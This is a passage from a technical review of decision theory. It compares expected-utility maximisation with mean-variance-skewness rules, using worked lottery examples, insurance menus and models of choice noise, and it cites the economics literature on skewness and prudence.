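| Mean | 29.80 | 30.03 |
| Variance | 102.0 | 101.0 |
| Third central moment | 20.6 | 22.7 |
| Three-moment approximation to c | £28.14 | £28.40 |
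| Exact certainty equivalent | £28.04 | £27.89 |

The buyer still prefers the lottery on the left, although the series converges for both. The deciding difference is again in the fourth moment.

Brockett and Kahane's theorem covers every utility function whose derivatives alternate in sign and are never zero, a condition that excludes quadratics and cubics. Their proof uses the theory of Tchebychev systems, which deals with the expected values a function can have when some moments are fixed.

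The counterexamples can use ordinary-looking distributions. Brockett and Kahane show that a person may prefer the higher variance even when the distributions have a single peak and are as close to normal as one likes. Brockett and Garven (1998), in *A Reexamination of the Relationship Between Preferences and Moment Orderings*, construct pairs of continuous, single-peaked distributions with equal means in which the preferred one has the larger variance and the lower positive skewness. Distributions with similar shapes can have very different expected utilities because utility can be very sensitive to rare outcomes. A one-in-a-million chance of near ruin is invisible on a graph, but it can lower expected logarithmic utility by any amount, depending on how close the outcome is to ruin.

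Defenders of the Taylor argument usually reply that a positive u‴ implies liking skewness "other things being equal". Brockett and Garven answer that other things cannot be equal, or, as they put it in the working-paper version (1994), that "all else the same" is "all the same". Suppose two lotteries have the same mean and the same central moments from the fourth upwards. In very high moments, the outcomes furthest from the mean outweigh the rest, so the two lotteries must give the same probabilities to the same furthest outcomes. The same argument then applies to the next furthest outcomes, and so on until none are left. The lotteries are therefore identical, so their third moments cannot differ.

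This argument defeats the idea of changing skewness alone, but an analyst can still hold the mean and variance fixed and ask what a typical increase in skewness does. The answer then depends on the lotteries and on the person's wealth. Baumann gives a useful pair, each with a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $100:

- Lottery D loses $10, except for one chance in 401 of winning $1,995. Its S is 19.95.
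- Lottery H loses $50 with probability 0.8 and wins $174.31 with probability of almost 0.2. It also has one chance in 100,000 of winning $13,959 and one in a trillion of losing $100. Its S is 28.3.

A buyer with logarithmic utility and $200 prefers D, the less skewed lottery. The certainty equivalent of final wealth is $191.16 with D and $180.11 with H, whereas the three-moment approximation gives $419 and $610. A buyer with $50,000 prefers H, as the approximation predicts, but by less than a tenth of a cent. At this wealth, variance lowers the value of either lottery by about 10 cents and skewness raises it by less than half a cent. Logarithmic utility of total wealth therefore cannot explain a strong preference for H in someone with $50,000.

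### Expanding around a different point

The weights in the usual expansion change with the mean, so an investor who compares portfolios has to recalculate them for each one. Whelan (2026), in *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets*, avoids this by expanding around the wealth the investor would have with everything in the risk-free asset. For a lottery, the matching point is the person's wealth w without it. If g is the gain or loss, then

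EU ≈ u(w) + u′(w)E[g] + ½u″(w)E[g²] + ⅙u‴(w)E[g³].

The weights are now the same for every lottery at that level of wealth. Because they multiply raw moments, this approximation is an expected utility with a cubic utility function, and it has the faults of a cubic. For the logarithmic buyer, the approximating function becomes risk seeking for gains above half of existing wealth w, and the full series still diverges for gains larger than w.

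Whelan tested the method on US returns from July 1926 to February 2026. With two moments, it gives the same mix of risky assets as standard mean-variance analysis. For power utility, this two-moment rule achieved at least 95% of the available gain in expected utility over splitting the same total equally among the risky assets. The comparison left out logarithmic utility with ten industry portfolios, because in that case the rule produced holdings of more than four times the investor's wealth, which would have lost the investor everything in some months. No polynomial can reproduce how logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

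Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, added the third moment. For a logarithmic investor choosing between US stocks and bonds, this raised the share of stocks in the risky portfolio only from 40.2% to 41.6%, but it raised total risky holdings by about 14%. Including the fourth moment too put the total about 6% below the two-moment figure, compared with 3.5% below for the exact optimum. Adding skewness alone therefore moved total risky holdings away from the exact optimum.

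Other researchers change the variable of the expansion instead of the point around which they expand. Skoulakis (2012), in *On the quality of Taylor approximations to expected utility*, compares expansions in an investor's return with expansions in its logarithm. The expansion in the logarithm is exact after one term for logarithmic utility, and converges at every positive level of wealth for other power functions. Garlappi and Skoulakis (2011), in *Taylor series approximations to expected utility and optimal portfolio choice*, give general conditions for convergence and a way to make the expansion more precise when returns are skewed. However, a series in log returns uses the moments of log wealth, which can differ from the moments of wealth itself. For example, a lottery whose log payoff is symmetric has a positively skewed payoff in pounds.

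### Comparisons that the third moment can settle

Researchers still claim that a positive u‴ means a liking for skewness, despite the counterexamples. *Further examples of the impact of skewness on the expected utility* documents this and gives cases from occupational choice, gambling and experiments in which the claim is wrong, and one experimental case in which it is right.

It is right when the lotteries' shapes differ in a suitable way. Haas (2007), in *Do investors dislike kurtosis?*, takes this approach to the fourth moment. Haas agrees that the signs of derivatives imply nothing general about preferences over moments, but defines higher kurtosis by shape. Of two symmetric distributions with the same mean and variance, the one with the higher peak and fatter tails has higher kurtosis. Anyone whose utility function has first four derivatives of the usual signs then finds the distribution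 with lower kurtosis at least as good.

Chiu (2010), in *Skewness Preference, Risk Taking and Expected Utility Maximisation*, does the same for skewness. Chiu regards the truncated Taylor series as reasonable only for small risks, and relies instead on the condition mentioned in the section on stochastic dominance. That condition is necessary and sufficient for anyone's preferences among a set of distributions to depend only on the mean, variance and third moment. Where it holds, a positive u‴ implies a liking for skewness at any stakes, without approximation.

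## Lotteries on which the two cannot be told apart

A three-moment rule can reproduce any expected-utility ranking of lotteries that meet Chiu's condition. Symmonds and colleagues claimed much more broadly that expected utility and models based on summary statistics always "make identical choice predictions".

### From polynomials to identical predictions

The premise that a polynomial can approximate any utility function holds if the function is continuous and payoffs stay within a fixed range. The expected value of a polynomial depends only on the lottery's moments, so some rule based on moments can then approximate any given maximiser's expected utility as closely as we like, although the two may still predict different choices.

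The approximation may need many moments. The even chance of £20 or £40 has the same first three moments as the three-outcome lottery (£10, £30 or £50). Their fourth moments differ, but other pairs of lotteries match on four moments, or on any larger number, and still differ in expected utility.

The weights must also be able to vary. Even for a cubic utility function, which needs only three moments, the weight on variance depends on the mean. A rule with fixed weights can match the cubic exactly if all the lotteries have the same mean and the rule uses the third central moment. Symmonds and colleagues kept the means of their gambles nearly constant, between £1.26 and £1.34, but the formula they fitted uses the standardised skewness S instead of the third central moment, σ³S. The variances of their gambles ran from 0.1 to 0.7, so a unit of S affects expected cubic utility about 18 times as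 much in the most variable gambles as in the least variable ones, while the fitted formula gives it the same weight in all of them.

The argument gives a moment rule for every utility function, but some moment rules have no corresponding utility function. The linear standardised form is one, as the common-ratio example showed.

The claim is exactly true when the lotteries use only a few fixed amounts of money. If every lottery pays £0, £10, £20 or £30, the first three moments and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 give four linear equations with a single solution for the four probabilities. The moments therefore determine the lottery, and any ranking of the lotteries can be reproduced by some three-moment rule. With three fixed amounts, the mean and variance are enough. Stefánsson's version of Allais's problem uses only £0, £2,400 and £2,500, so even the choices that violate independence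 in it are consistent with some function of mean and variance, though perhaps a strange one.

### Two-outcome lotteries

A two-outcome lottery has three free numbers: its two payoffs and the probability of the higher one. Ebert (2015), in *On skewed risks in economic models and experiments*, showed how to replace them with the first three moments. If p is the chance of the higher payoff, then S = (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)). Squaring this gives p(1 − p) = 1/(4 + S²), and therefore

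p = ½(1 − S/√(4 + S²)).

The payoffs follow from the mean and standard deviation:

higher payoff = μ + σ√((1 − p)/p),

lower payoff = μ − σ√(p/(1 − p)).

Each combination of a mean, a positive standard deviation and a value of S determines exactly one such lottery. If S = 1.5, for example, p is ½(1 − 1.5/2.5) = 0.2, so the higher payoff is two standard deviations above the mean and the lower is half a standard deviation below it.

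Substituting these payoffs into the expected utility formula gives

EU = p × u(μ + σ√((1 − p)/p)) + (1 − p) × u(μ − σ√(p/(1 − p))),

where p depends only on S. This is a three-moment rule, and it is exact for every utility function.

Nothing here is special to expected utility. With rank-dependent probability weighting and money at face value, the same substitution gives V = μ + σg(S), where

g(S) = w(p)√((1 − p)/p) − (1 − w(p))√(p/(1 − p)).

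The next table applies three rules to lotteries with a mean of £30 and a standard deviation of £10. The weighting function is Tversky and Kahneman's.

| Lottery | S | Logarithmic utility | Probability weighting | μ − 0.2σ + 0.5S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 (20%) or £35 (80%) | −1.5 | £27.24 | £25.19 | £27.25 |
| £20 or £40 (50% each) | 0 | £28.28 | £28.41 | £28.00 |
| £25 (80%) or £50 (20%) | 1.5 | £28.72 | £31.52 | £28.75 |

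All three rules rank the lotteries in the same order, and the logarithm and the linear standardised form give almost the same value for two of the lotteries. An observer could still reject the linear form by changing the stakes. If every payoff is ten times smaller, the logarithmic values are ten times smaller too, but the linear form gives £2.05, £2.80 and £3.55, the last of which is more than the lottery's mean of £3.

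Two-outcome lotteries can therefore test particular formulas, but not whether a person follows *some* three-moment rule. They can test whether the person has *some* utility function, because no utility function allows both choices in the common-ratio example, which used only sure amounts and two-outcome lotteries.

Choices between such lotteries can contradict every moment rule in one way, by depending on how the two lotteries' payoffs are correlated. The substitution assumes that each lottery's value doesn't depend on the alternative. *Salience and Skewness Preferences*, by Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster, tests a theory without this assumption, in which people pay most attention to the events where the two payoffs differ most. Suppose the choice is between the first and last lotteries in the table, and a single random draw decides both. If the last lottery pays £50 exactly when the first pays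 £10, the last is either £40 better or £10 worse. If the last pays £50 only when the first pays £35, and the first pays £10 only when the last pays £25, the last is either £15 better or £10 worse. Each lottery has the same payoffs and probabilities in both cases, so moment rules, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory all require the same choice. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster varied the correlation in this way and found that it affected what people chose.

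### When one payoff is fixed

Symmonds and colleagues used gambles with three to nine outcomes because, they said, an experimenter cannot vary the moments of a two-outcome gamble independently. Ebert's formulas show that an experimenter can vary the first three moments independently if both payoffs can change. If the lower payoff is always zero, only the higher payoff and its probability can change, so the mean and standard deviation determine the skewness, S = σ/μ − μ/σ.

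This matters for betting data, where the loser usually gets nothing. In *Skewness Preferences*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider (2022) analysed 4,450,585 decisions from the online poker site Pokerstars, made when two players had finished betting and only the remaining cards would decide the winner. Each player could keep the lottery, which paid the pot or nothing with known probabilities, or take 99% of its expected payout for certain. They assumed a value function linear in mean, variance and S, and estimated how each moment affected the use of this insurance. Skewness had a strong effect and variance had almost none.

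Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues criticise earlier work on racetrack betting because a change in variance could explain any effect attributed to skewness. Their own data contain pairs of lotteries with equal variance and opposite skewness, since one player's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing. Variance therefore cannot explain differences within a pair, but the means still differ. With a $100 pot and winning chances of 30% and 70%, the means are $30 and $70. Because S follows from the mean and standard deviation, some function of those two alone would describe the choices just as well. The evidence for skewness therefore depends on assuming that the value function is linear.

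### Lotteries that share a shape

Even fewer moments are enough if all the lotteries have the same shape. Meyer (1987) identified such a condition, the location-scale condition, which Hans-Werner Sinn had used in 1983. It requires every lottery on offer to have the same distribution as μ + σX, where X is a single random quantity with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Choosing a lottery then means choosing only μ and σ, and expected utility, E[u(μ + σX)], is a function of those two numbers, however skewed X is.

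The investor with £100 faces such a set when choosing how much to put into the speculative share, which pays six times the stake with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With £k in the share and the rest in cash, final wealth is either 100 + 5k or 100 − k. The mean is 100 + 0.2k, the standard deviation is 2.4k, and S is 1.5 for every positive k. A logarithmic investor puts £4 into the share. So does an investor who maximises μ − 0.00434σ², and adding a term for S with a fixed weight would not change the choice between positive holdings. An observer can therefore learn nothing about either investor's taste for skewness from these investments.

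In *Two Moment Decision Models and Expected Utility Maximization*, Meyer explains that the condition usually holds because the payoff is a linear function of a single random quantity. Examples are Tobin's choice between cash and bonds, and a firm that must set its output before it knows the price. With two or more risky assets, the condition normally fails because different portfolios have return distributions of different shapes.

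Some other families of distributions also have just two free parameters, but risk-averse people's choices within them may not fit mean-variance analysis. Meyer cites a family constructed by Rothschild and Stiglitz in which mean and variance determine every choice, but risk-averse people prefer the *higher* variance when the means are equal, the opposite of what mean-variance analysis assumes.

Sinn (1990) points out in *Expected Utility, μ-σ Preferences, and Linear Distribution Classes* that the function of μ and σ also depends on the shape of X. In the table of two-outcome lotteries, the logarithmic buyer gives three different values to lotteries with the same mean and standard deviation. A mean-variance rule estimated from lotteries of one shape may therefore fail on lotteries of another, so a test of the rule should use lotteries of a different shape.

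Particular formulas can fail even without such a change. Sinn notes that a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser's indifference curves are flat where the standard deviation is zero, so the first small amount of risk barely lowers a lottery's value. Under μ − aσ, each unit of standard deviation lowers the value by a. An investor who followed that rule would put everything into the speculative share if a were below 1/12 and nothing if a were above it, so an investor who puts £4 out of £100 into the share provides evidence against the rule.

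Finkelshtain and Bar-Shira, in *Two-Moments-Decision Models and Utility-Representable Preferences*, extended the result beyond expected utility. If some value function represents a person's preferences, then a function of mean and standard deviation also represents them on a location-scale set, even if the person violates independence. Finkelshtain and Bar-Shira count this generality as an advantage, because analysts can use the two-moment approach without deciding whether expected utility holds. It also means that no consistent ranking within such a set could be evidence against that approach.

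Choices within this set can, however, contradict expected utility. Borch's two tickets have the same shape, and indifference between them is inconsistent with every increasing utility function. Independence is harder to test directly, because a mixture of two lotteries usually has a different shape from either and so lies outside the set.

### Chiu's wider class

Chiu's condition covers both two-outcome lotteries and location-scale sets. It standardises each lottery by subtracting the mean from the payoffs and dividing by the standard deviation. Chiu calls a pair of lotteries skewness comparable if their standardised versions are identical or one has less downside risk than the other. The two houses are skewness comparable. The even chance of £20 or £40 and the three-outcome lottery compared with it are not, because they differ in shape even though both have an S of zero.

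If every pair of lotteries in a set is comparable, no two different lotteries in the set can have the same mean, variance and S. If two did, their rescaled versions would have equal third moments, but the one with less downside risk must have a higher third moment. The three moments therefore identify each lottery in the set, so some function of them can reproduce any ranking of those lotteries.

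The same choice then has two correct descriptions. For example, a household has a 10% risk of losing £5,000 in a burglary, and an alarm that costs £250 would halve the risk. The alarm leaves the mean unchanged, lowers the standard deviation from £1,500 to about £1,090 and moves S from −2.67 to −4.13. The household weighs a smaller spread against more negative skewness in terms of moments, or its risk aversion against its prudence in terms of expected utility. An observer cannot tell from its decision about the alarm which calculation it performs.

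### What equal moments hide

Experimenters who want to isolate skewness often hold the mean and variance constant, but then the quadratic term of the utility function u has no effect on choices. Lotteries with the same mean and variance also have the same E[X²], so adding any multiple of x² to u changes every lottery's expected utility by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

In the table of two-outcome lotteries, E[X²] is always 30² + 10² = 1,000, so the utility function ln x + 0.01x² gives each lottery an expected utility exactly 10 above its expected logarithm. A person with this function therefore ranks the lotteries as the logarithmic buyer does. But the function is convex for all amounts above about £7.07, which includes every payoff in the table, so this person is risk seeking over these payoffs, while the logarithmic buyer is risk averse. No choice between these lotteries,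 or between any others with that mean and variance, can separate the two people. Offering £30 for certain would separate them, because the logarithmic buyer prefers it to all three lotteries and the other person prefers any of the lotteries to it.

Such an experiment can still reveal something about the third derivative of u, because adding a multiple of x² to u leaves that derivative unchanged. But if the lotteries have only two outcomes, prudent expected-utility maximisers make the same choices as people whose three-moment rule puts a positive weight on skewness. This is because both always choose the lottery with the higher S.

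Zhao (2025), in *Identifying Risk Attitude with Moment-Restricted Lotteries*, covers the general case in which all the available lotteries give the same expected value to some function φ(x). Choices then determine the utility function only up to the usual rescaling and the addition of a multiple of φ. Economists commonly assume that utility belongs to the HARA family, which includes logarithmic, power, exponential and quadratic functions. Zhao shows that this assumption generally makes the utility function unique again, but warns that the result may be misleading. Given enough choices from the person with utility ln x + 0.01x², an analyst who assumed HARA would recover ln x, because the true function is outside the family, and would conclude that a risk seeker is risk averse.

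### Insurance menus

The restriction can arise without an experimenter imposing it. Zhao shows that an ordinary menu of insurance contracts satisfies such a condition if full cover offers the highest payout relative to its premium. *Identifying Risk Attitude with Moment-Restricted Lotteries* also reviews a sizeable literature with this problem.

For example, someone might have £10,000 and a 10% risk of losing £5,000. A deductible is the part of the loss that the customer must pay.

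| Contract | Premium | Payout after a loss | Payout per £1 of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | £670 | £5,000 | £7.50 |
| £1,000 deductible | £565 | £4,000 | £7.10 |
| £2,500 deductible | £384 | £2,500 | £6.50 |
| No insurance | £0 | £0 | – |

These premiums make a customer with logarithmic utility indifferent between all four options, apart from rounding to the nearest pound. The logarithm therefore serves as φ, and adding or subtracting a multiple of it from a customer's utility function changes no choice from this menu. A customer with utility √x is risk averse, while one with utility √x − 30 ln x is risk seeking for wealth between £3,600 and £14,400 and still prefers more money to less. Both rank the options in the same order, with no insurance first and full cover last, so removing options from the menu would not help to tell them apart.

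Choices from the menu provide no evidence about skewness preferences either. The three options other than full cover are two-outcome lotteries with the same 10% chance of the worse result, so each has an S of −2.67. They form a location-scale set, and full cover has a standard deviation of zero.

Applied work avoids these gaps by assuming a form for u. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) describes deductible choices as lotteries of this kind and assumes that each customer's utility function comes from a family such as constant absolute or constant relative risk aversion. A single number then describes the customer's attitude to risk, and for any two deductibles, the customer takes the lower one if that number is above a cutoff. The cutoff is informative only if the family is right. Premiums and loss probabilities differ between customers, which adds variety, but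 pooling customers requires assumptions about how their tastes are related. Zhao instead asks for more variety in the lotteries themselves and gives a condition on how many independent ways they must vary.

### Broad hypotheses and fitted formulas

Researchers who compare the two theories on real choices fit a specific formula from each, rather than testing every function of the moments against every utility function. Symmonds and colleagues fitted the formula μ + ρσ² + λS, with two fixed weights, and compared it with power utility, which has one adjustable number for risk aversion. These specific formulas make different predictions, so choices can favour one over the other, contrary to the claim that behaviour can never separate the theories.

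The result then applies to the formulas, but not necessarily to the theories behind them. A risk-averse power function is always prudent, so it cannot describe someone who dislikes both variance and positive skewness, as 8 of the 23 subjects appeared to, but other utility functions can. For example, u(x) = 30x − x³ is increasing and concave for amounts up to about £3.16, and its third derivative is −6. For gambles with a mean of £1.30, expected utility is a constant minus 3.9σ² minus the third central moment. Someone with this utility function would appear to follow a moment rule with fixed weights, and power utility would fit their choices badly even though every choice maximised expected utility.

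## Lotteries on which the predictions differ

To tell the theories apart, an observer needs pairs of lotteries on which their predictions differ. For some pairs, a choice could contradict every version of a theory, whatever its weights or utility function. Other pairs test only one formula, or only people with a certain kind of utility function.

### Equal first three moments

The earlier comparison between an even chance of £20 or £40 and a lottery over £10, £30 and £50 can be restated as gains and losses of any size. For example, suppose lottery X wins or loses £1 at even odds, and lottery Y wins £2 with probability 1/8, loses £2 with probability 1/8 and otherwise pays nothing. The first three moments are again equal, so every three-moment rule ranks the lotteries equally, whatever its weights. Y has four times the fourth central moment of X.

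Expected utility allows either preference, depending on the fourth derivative of u. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2005), in *Putting Risk in its Proper Place*, define temperance using two independent risks that each average zero. A temperate person prefers an even chance of facing one risk or the other to an even chance of facing both or neither. If each risk is a coin toss for £1, the temperate option is X and the alternative is Y. They prove that an expected-utility maximiser with a smooth u makes the temperate choice for all such risks and at every level of wealth if and only if the fourth derivative is never positive.

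Ebert showed that all the commonly used utility functions imply an aversion to kurtosis, and logarithmic, fractional-power and exponential functions all predict X. But some expected-utility maximisers would choose Y. *On the Robustness of Higher Order Risk Preferences* describes "mixed risk lovers", who dislike increases in risk of odd orders, such as downside risk, but like those of even orders. A clear preference for either lottery therefore counts against every three-moment rule, but not against expected utility as a whole.

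The effect is hard to detect because it is small unless the stakes are a large share of the buyer's wealth. If X wins or loses £h and Y wins or loses £2h, a logarithmic buyer with wealth w values X about 0.75h⁴/w³ more than Y. With £10 and h = 1, the exact certainty equivalents are £9.9499 for X and £9.9491 for Y, a difference of about 0.08p. With h = 4, they are £9.17 and £8.80. The difference is then 36p, about 470 times as large, but a buyer of Y risks losing £8 of the £10.

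The test therefore needs stakes that are large relative to the amount u applies to. If u applies to total wealth and the buyer has £30,000, stakes of h = £100 produce a difference of about 0.0003p, which no experiment could detect. The pair is useful with ordinary stakes only if people judge a lottery against a small sum, such as their payment for taking part. Economists call this narrow framing. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) lists it as one of two common explanations for caution over small bets. Such explanations are needed because Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that a utility function curved enough to explain this caution implies implausible choices over large bets. Indifference at small stakes would count against logarithmic utility of a £10 budget, but not against logarithmic utility of total wealth.

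Probability weighting also predicts a preference for X. If we use Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, take money at face value and treat all final amounts as gains, X is worth more than Y by about 6.4% of h. When h is £1, that is 6p, about eighty times the difference for the logarithmic buyer. A strong preference for X at small stakes would therefore refute three-moment rules without supporting the usual form of expected utility.

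A rule with four moments can also explain a preference for X. An experimenter can test such a rule with Ebert's mirror-image lotteries, which have the same first four moments (see the section on stochastic dominance). *Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference* extends its results to all higher moments, so adding more moments to a rule does not remove the problem.

### Shrinking the stakes

Another kind of test shrinks every payoff by multiplying it by a smaller and smaller number t, and relies on a distinction between two kinds of risk aversion. Segal and Spivak (1996), in *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability*, consider the premium a person would pay to avoid t times a risk that averages zero. Risk aversion is first-order if the premium is proportional to t for small t. If u is twice differentiable, the premium is instead proportional to the variance, and so to t². Epstein and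 Zin (1990), in *'First-order' risk aversion*, explain that a smooth utility function is close to a straight line over small distances, so its slope alone creates no aversion to risk.

According to *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021), a person with first-order risk aversion may buy full insurance at more than its fair price, or hold none of an asset with a positive expected return. A person with second-order risk aversion does neither. For example, someone with logarithmic utility and £100 finds an even chance of winning £11 or losing £10 slightly unattractive, but finds it attractive when both amounts are ten times smaller. Someone who ranks lotteries by μ − 0.5σ refuses it at every scale.

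*A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) classifies expected utility as first-order if u has a kink, an amount at which its slope changes abruptly. Refusing small favourable bets is therefore evidence against a smooth u, but a kink at the person's current wealth could explain it.

The same idea applies to skewness. One fair bet wins £40 with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses £10. Its mirror image loses £40 with probability 0.2 and otherwise wins £10. Both have a standard deviation of £20, but the first has a standardised skewness of +1.5 and the second −1.5. The table shows how much more the first bet is worth than the second under five rules.

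| Rule | Full stakes | One tenth | One hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility, wealth of £100 | 87p | 0.08p | 0.00008p |
| Variance form, b = 1/30,000 per £² | 80p | 0.08p | 0.00008p |
| Cube-root form, b = 0.1 | £4.58 | 46p | 4.6p |
| Probability weighting, money at face value | £12.67 | £1.27 | 13p |
| Linear standardised form, b = £0.10 | 30p | 30p | 30p |

The effect of skewness falls with t³ under both smooth expected utility and the variance form, so shrinking the stakes cannot distinguish the two. The effect falls with t in the cube-root form and under probability weighting. In the linear standardised form, the effect does not fall, but the penalty for standard deviation falls with t.

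All five rules favour the positively skewed bet at every scale, so asking people to choose between the two bets does little to tell the rules apart. A better test is to let people accept or refuse each bet separately. With a = 0.5 and b = £0.10, a person who follows the linear standardised form refuses the positively skewed bet at full stakes but accepts it when t is below 0.015 (at t = 0.015, the bet wins 60p or loses 15p). The same person refuses the mirror image at every scale. A smooth utility function cannot lead someone to accept one bet and refuse the other at very small stakes, because the variance term then outweighs the skewness term. Someone with such a function accepts both bets if u is convex at current wealth and refuses both if it is concave.

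*Skewness preferences in choice under risk* (Ebert and Karehnke, 2019) gives a general form of this result. It defines first-order and higher-order skewness preferences, where the order expresses how important skewness is relative to mean and variance, and proves that skewness seeking cannot be first-order in expected utility. Ebert and Karehnke note that the leading theories of choice largely agree that people should like positive skewness but disagree about the order of this preference. Their companion paper, *First-order prudence and its implications for precautionary savings and the risk-free rate* (2023), classifies prudence as second-order when utility is smooth.

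A kink in u at current wealth cannot explain why someone would accept the positively skewed bet and refuse its mirror image at very small stakes. For such stakes, the change in expected utility is approximately the slope above current wealth times the expected gain, minus the slope below it times the expected loss. Both bets have an expected gain of £8 and an expected loss of £8 at full stakes, so a kink makes both attractive or both unattractive. Under probability weighting, the positively skewed bet is worth about +£3.04 and its mirror image about −£9.63, and both values shrink in proportion to t. Accepting the first and refusing the second at ever smaller stakes would therefore be good evidence against expected utility, but it would not show that the person follows a moment rule, because probability weighting predicts the same choices.

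### Raising the skewness at fixed stakes

An experimenter can also hold a lottery's mean and variance fixed, raise its skewness, and offer a choice between the lottery and its mean for certain. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues define a preference for skewness as choosing a two-outcome lottery over its mean if and only if the lottery's skewness is high enough. They argue that expected utility is inconsistent with such a preference because a strictly concave u always favours the certain amount.

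Their conclusion holds for risk-averse people but not for every utility function. The cubic from the section on exact agreement, u(x) = 400x − 30x² + x³ with x in thousands of pounds, satisfies their definition. At a mean of £5,000 and a standard deviation of £2,000, a person with this function prefers the lottery to a certain £5,000 only if S is above 7.5. When S is 7.5, the lottery offers roughly a 1.7% chance of £20,260 and otherwise pays about £4,740. The switch is therefore evidence against a concave utility function, but the observer needs other choices to rule out a function that is convex at high amounts.

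### Common ratios and dominated prizes

Common-ratio pairs can test every version of expected utility, including those with kinked or convex utility functions. No utility function allows the switch described earlier, in which someone prefers a certain £3 to an 80% chance of £4 but prefers a 20% chance of £4 to a 25% chance of £3. Probability weighting can produce this switch at any scale, but the linear standardised form can produce it only for some weights and stakes. These pairs cannot test moment rules as a class, because none of the lotteries has more than two outcomes.

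Dominated lotteries test expected utility and particular moment rules at once. No increasing u allows a person to choose £10 over £20 at the same odds, but the linear standardised form recommends the smaller prize whenever the chance p of winning is low enough. If a person chooses the larger prize, an observer can infer that

a < √(p/(1 − p)).

This requires a to be below 0.33 at a 10% chance and below 0.045 at a one-in-500 chance. If the same person also refuses the even-odds bet to win £11 or lose £10, which has zero skewness, then a must be above 0.5/10.5, or about 0.048. No value of a is both below 0.045 and above 0.048, and b does not affect either bound. Two ordinary choices can therefore refute the linear standardised form for all weights, and a buyer with logarithmic utility and £100 would make both.

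### Choice noise

These predictions assume that people always choose what they prefer. In practice, a person who faces the same pair twice may choose differently, because of inattention, miscalculation or a passing change of mood. The logit rule is a common model of this noise:

probability of choosing X = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(V(X) − V(Y)))).

Here V is the value of each lottery to the person, and λ measures how sensitive choices are to differences in value. If λ is zero, the person chooses each lottery with a probability of 50%. If λ is very large, the person almost always chooses the lottery with the higher value. When the two values are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero, so the probability of choosing either lottery is close to 50% for any moderate λ.

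For example, suppose a person choosing between two options picks the better one 90% of the time when it is worth £1 more, so that λ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 per pound. The following table shows the results for the equal-moment pair if this person has £10 and logarithmic utility. The last column is the number of independent choices needed for an 80% chance of rejecting a 50:50 split at the 5% level, using the normal approximation.

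| Stakes h | Difference in certainty equivalent | Chance of choosing X | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 0.08p | 50.04% | 11 million |
| £2 | 1.4p | 50.7% | 35,000 |
| £3 | 8.2p | 54.5% | 970 |
| £4 | 36p | 69.0% | 52 |

The experiment has no realistic chance of telling the theories apart at the smallest stakes, even though their predictions differ slightly. It is feasible at the largest stakes, but few people will answer the same question 52 times without remembering their earlier answers. Experimenters can vary the mean slightly or hide the pair of lotteries among other questions, but the choices may still not be independent.

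Common-ratio pairs can need fewer choices. A person with the same λ who weights probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman describe, and values money at face value, chooses the certain £3 about 78% of the time and the 20% chance of £4 about 59% of the time. It takes about 23 choices to detect the first majority and about 226 to detect the second. If the prizes were ten times larger and the noise stayed the same in pounds, six choices from each pair would be enough. But the noise may grow with the prizes, since people could take the same difference less seriously when all the amounts are large.

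### Why an even split does not prove indifference

Suppose a person chooses X in 26 out of 52 trials at the £4 stakes. The 95% interval for the true probability of choosing X runs from about 36% to 64%. With the λ assumed above, this is consistent with the person valuing either lottery up to about 25p more than the other. The result would be evidence against logarithmic utility of a £10 budget, which predicts a difference of 36p. Square-root utility predicts a difference of only 10p, and the observer would need about 610 choices to detect it. If λ is unknown, an even split may also mean that the person has a strong preference but chooses carelessly.

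An indifferent person also need not choose each lottery half the time, and may always pick the one on the left or the one with fewer outcomes. One remedy is to add a small bonus to every payoff of one lottery in one question, and to every payoff of the other lottery in a separate question. With an 18p bonus, anyone who follows a three-moment rule and likes a higher mean should prefer whichever lottery has the bonus. At the £4 stakes, the logarithmic buyer with £10 should prefer X both times. The bonus barely reduces the number of choices needed, but it replaces a prediction of indifference with a prediction about which lottery the person prefers.

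Pooled choices are also ambiguous, because a group can split evenly either when everyone is indifferent or when half of its members always choose X and half always choose Y. Asking each person twice helps to separate these cases, since indifferent people who choose at random repeat their answer only half the time. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, in *Nonlinear decision weights or moment-based preferences?*, warn that when people differ, fitting a model to pooled data can give misleading parameters and favour the wrong model. They add that the brain-imaging studies that fitted moment rules had few participants or few tasks because of the constraints of scanning.

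Noise can even look like a violation of expected utility. Under the logit rule, departures from expected utility can be more common in one direction than the other, although Starmer suggests that departures from a good theory should perhaps be equally likely in each direction. Independence makes the difference in expected utility between a 25% chance of £3 and a 20% chance of £4 a quarter of the difference between a certain £3 and an 80% chance of £4. An expected-utility maximiser who chooses the certain £3 90% of the time will therefore choose the 25% chance of £3 only 63% of the time. This person will make the Allais pattern of choices, the certain £3 and the 20% chance of £4, about 33% of the time and the opposite switch only 6% of the time. Better evidence against expected utility is one person who usually takes the certain £3 and usually takes the 20% chance of £4, because the logit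 rule cannot produce that from a fixed utility function.

The logit rule can overpredict how often people choose dominated lotteries. A one-in-500 chance of £20 has a mean only 2p higher than the same chance of £10, so the rule predicts that someone with linear utility will choose between them almost at random. But someone who notices that the odds are the same should almost never choose the £10 lottery. An analyst who assumes the same noise for every pair may therefore misjudge the evidence from pairs in which one lottery dominates the other.

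### Choosing a set of lotteries

Researchers often estimate the weights in a moment rule from many different lotteries, rather than repeating one pair. This approach works poorly if the moments move together. For example, suppose five lotteries pay £10 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and otherwise pay nothing. As the chance of winning rises, the standard deviation rises from £3 to £5 and the standardised skewness falls from 2.67 to zero, with a correlation of −0.99 between them.

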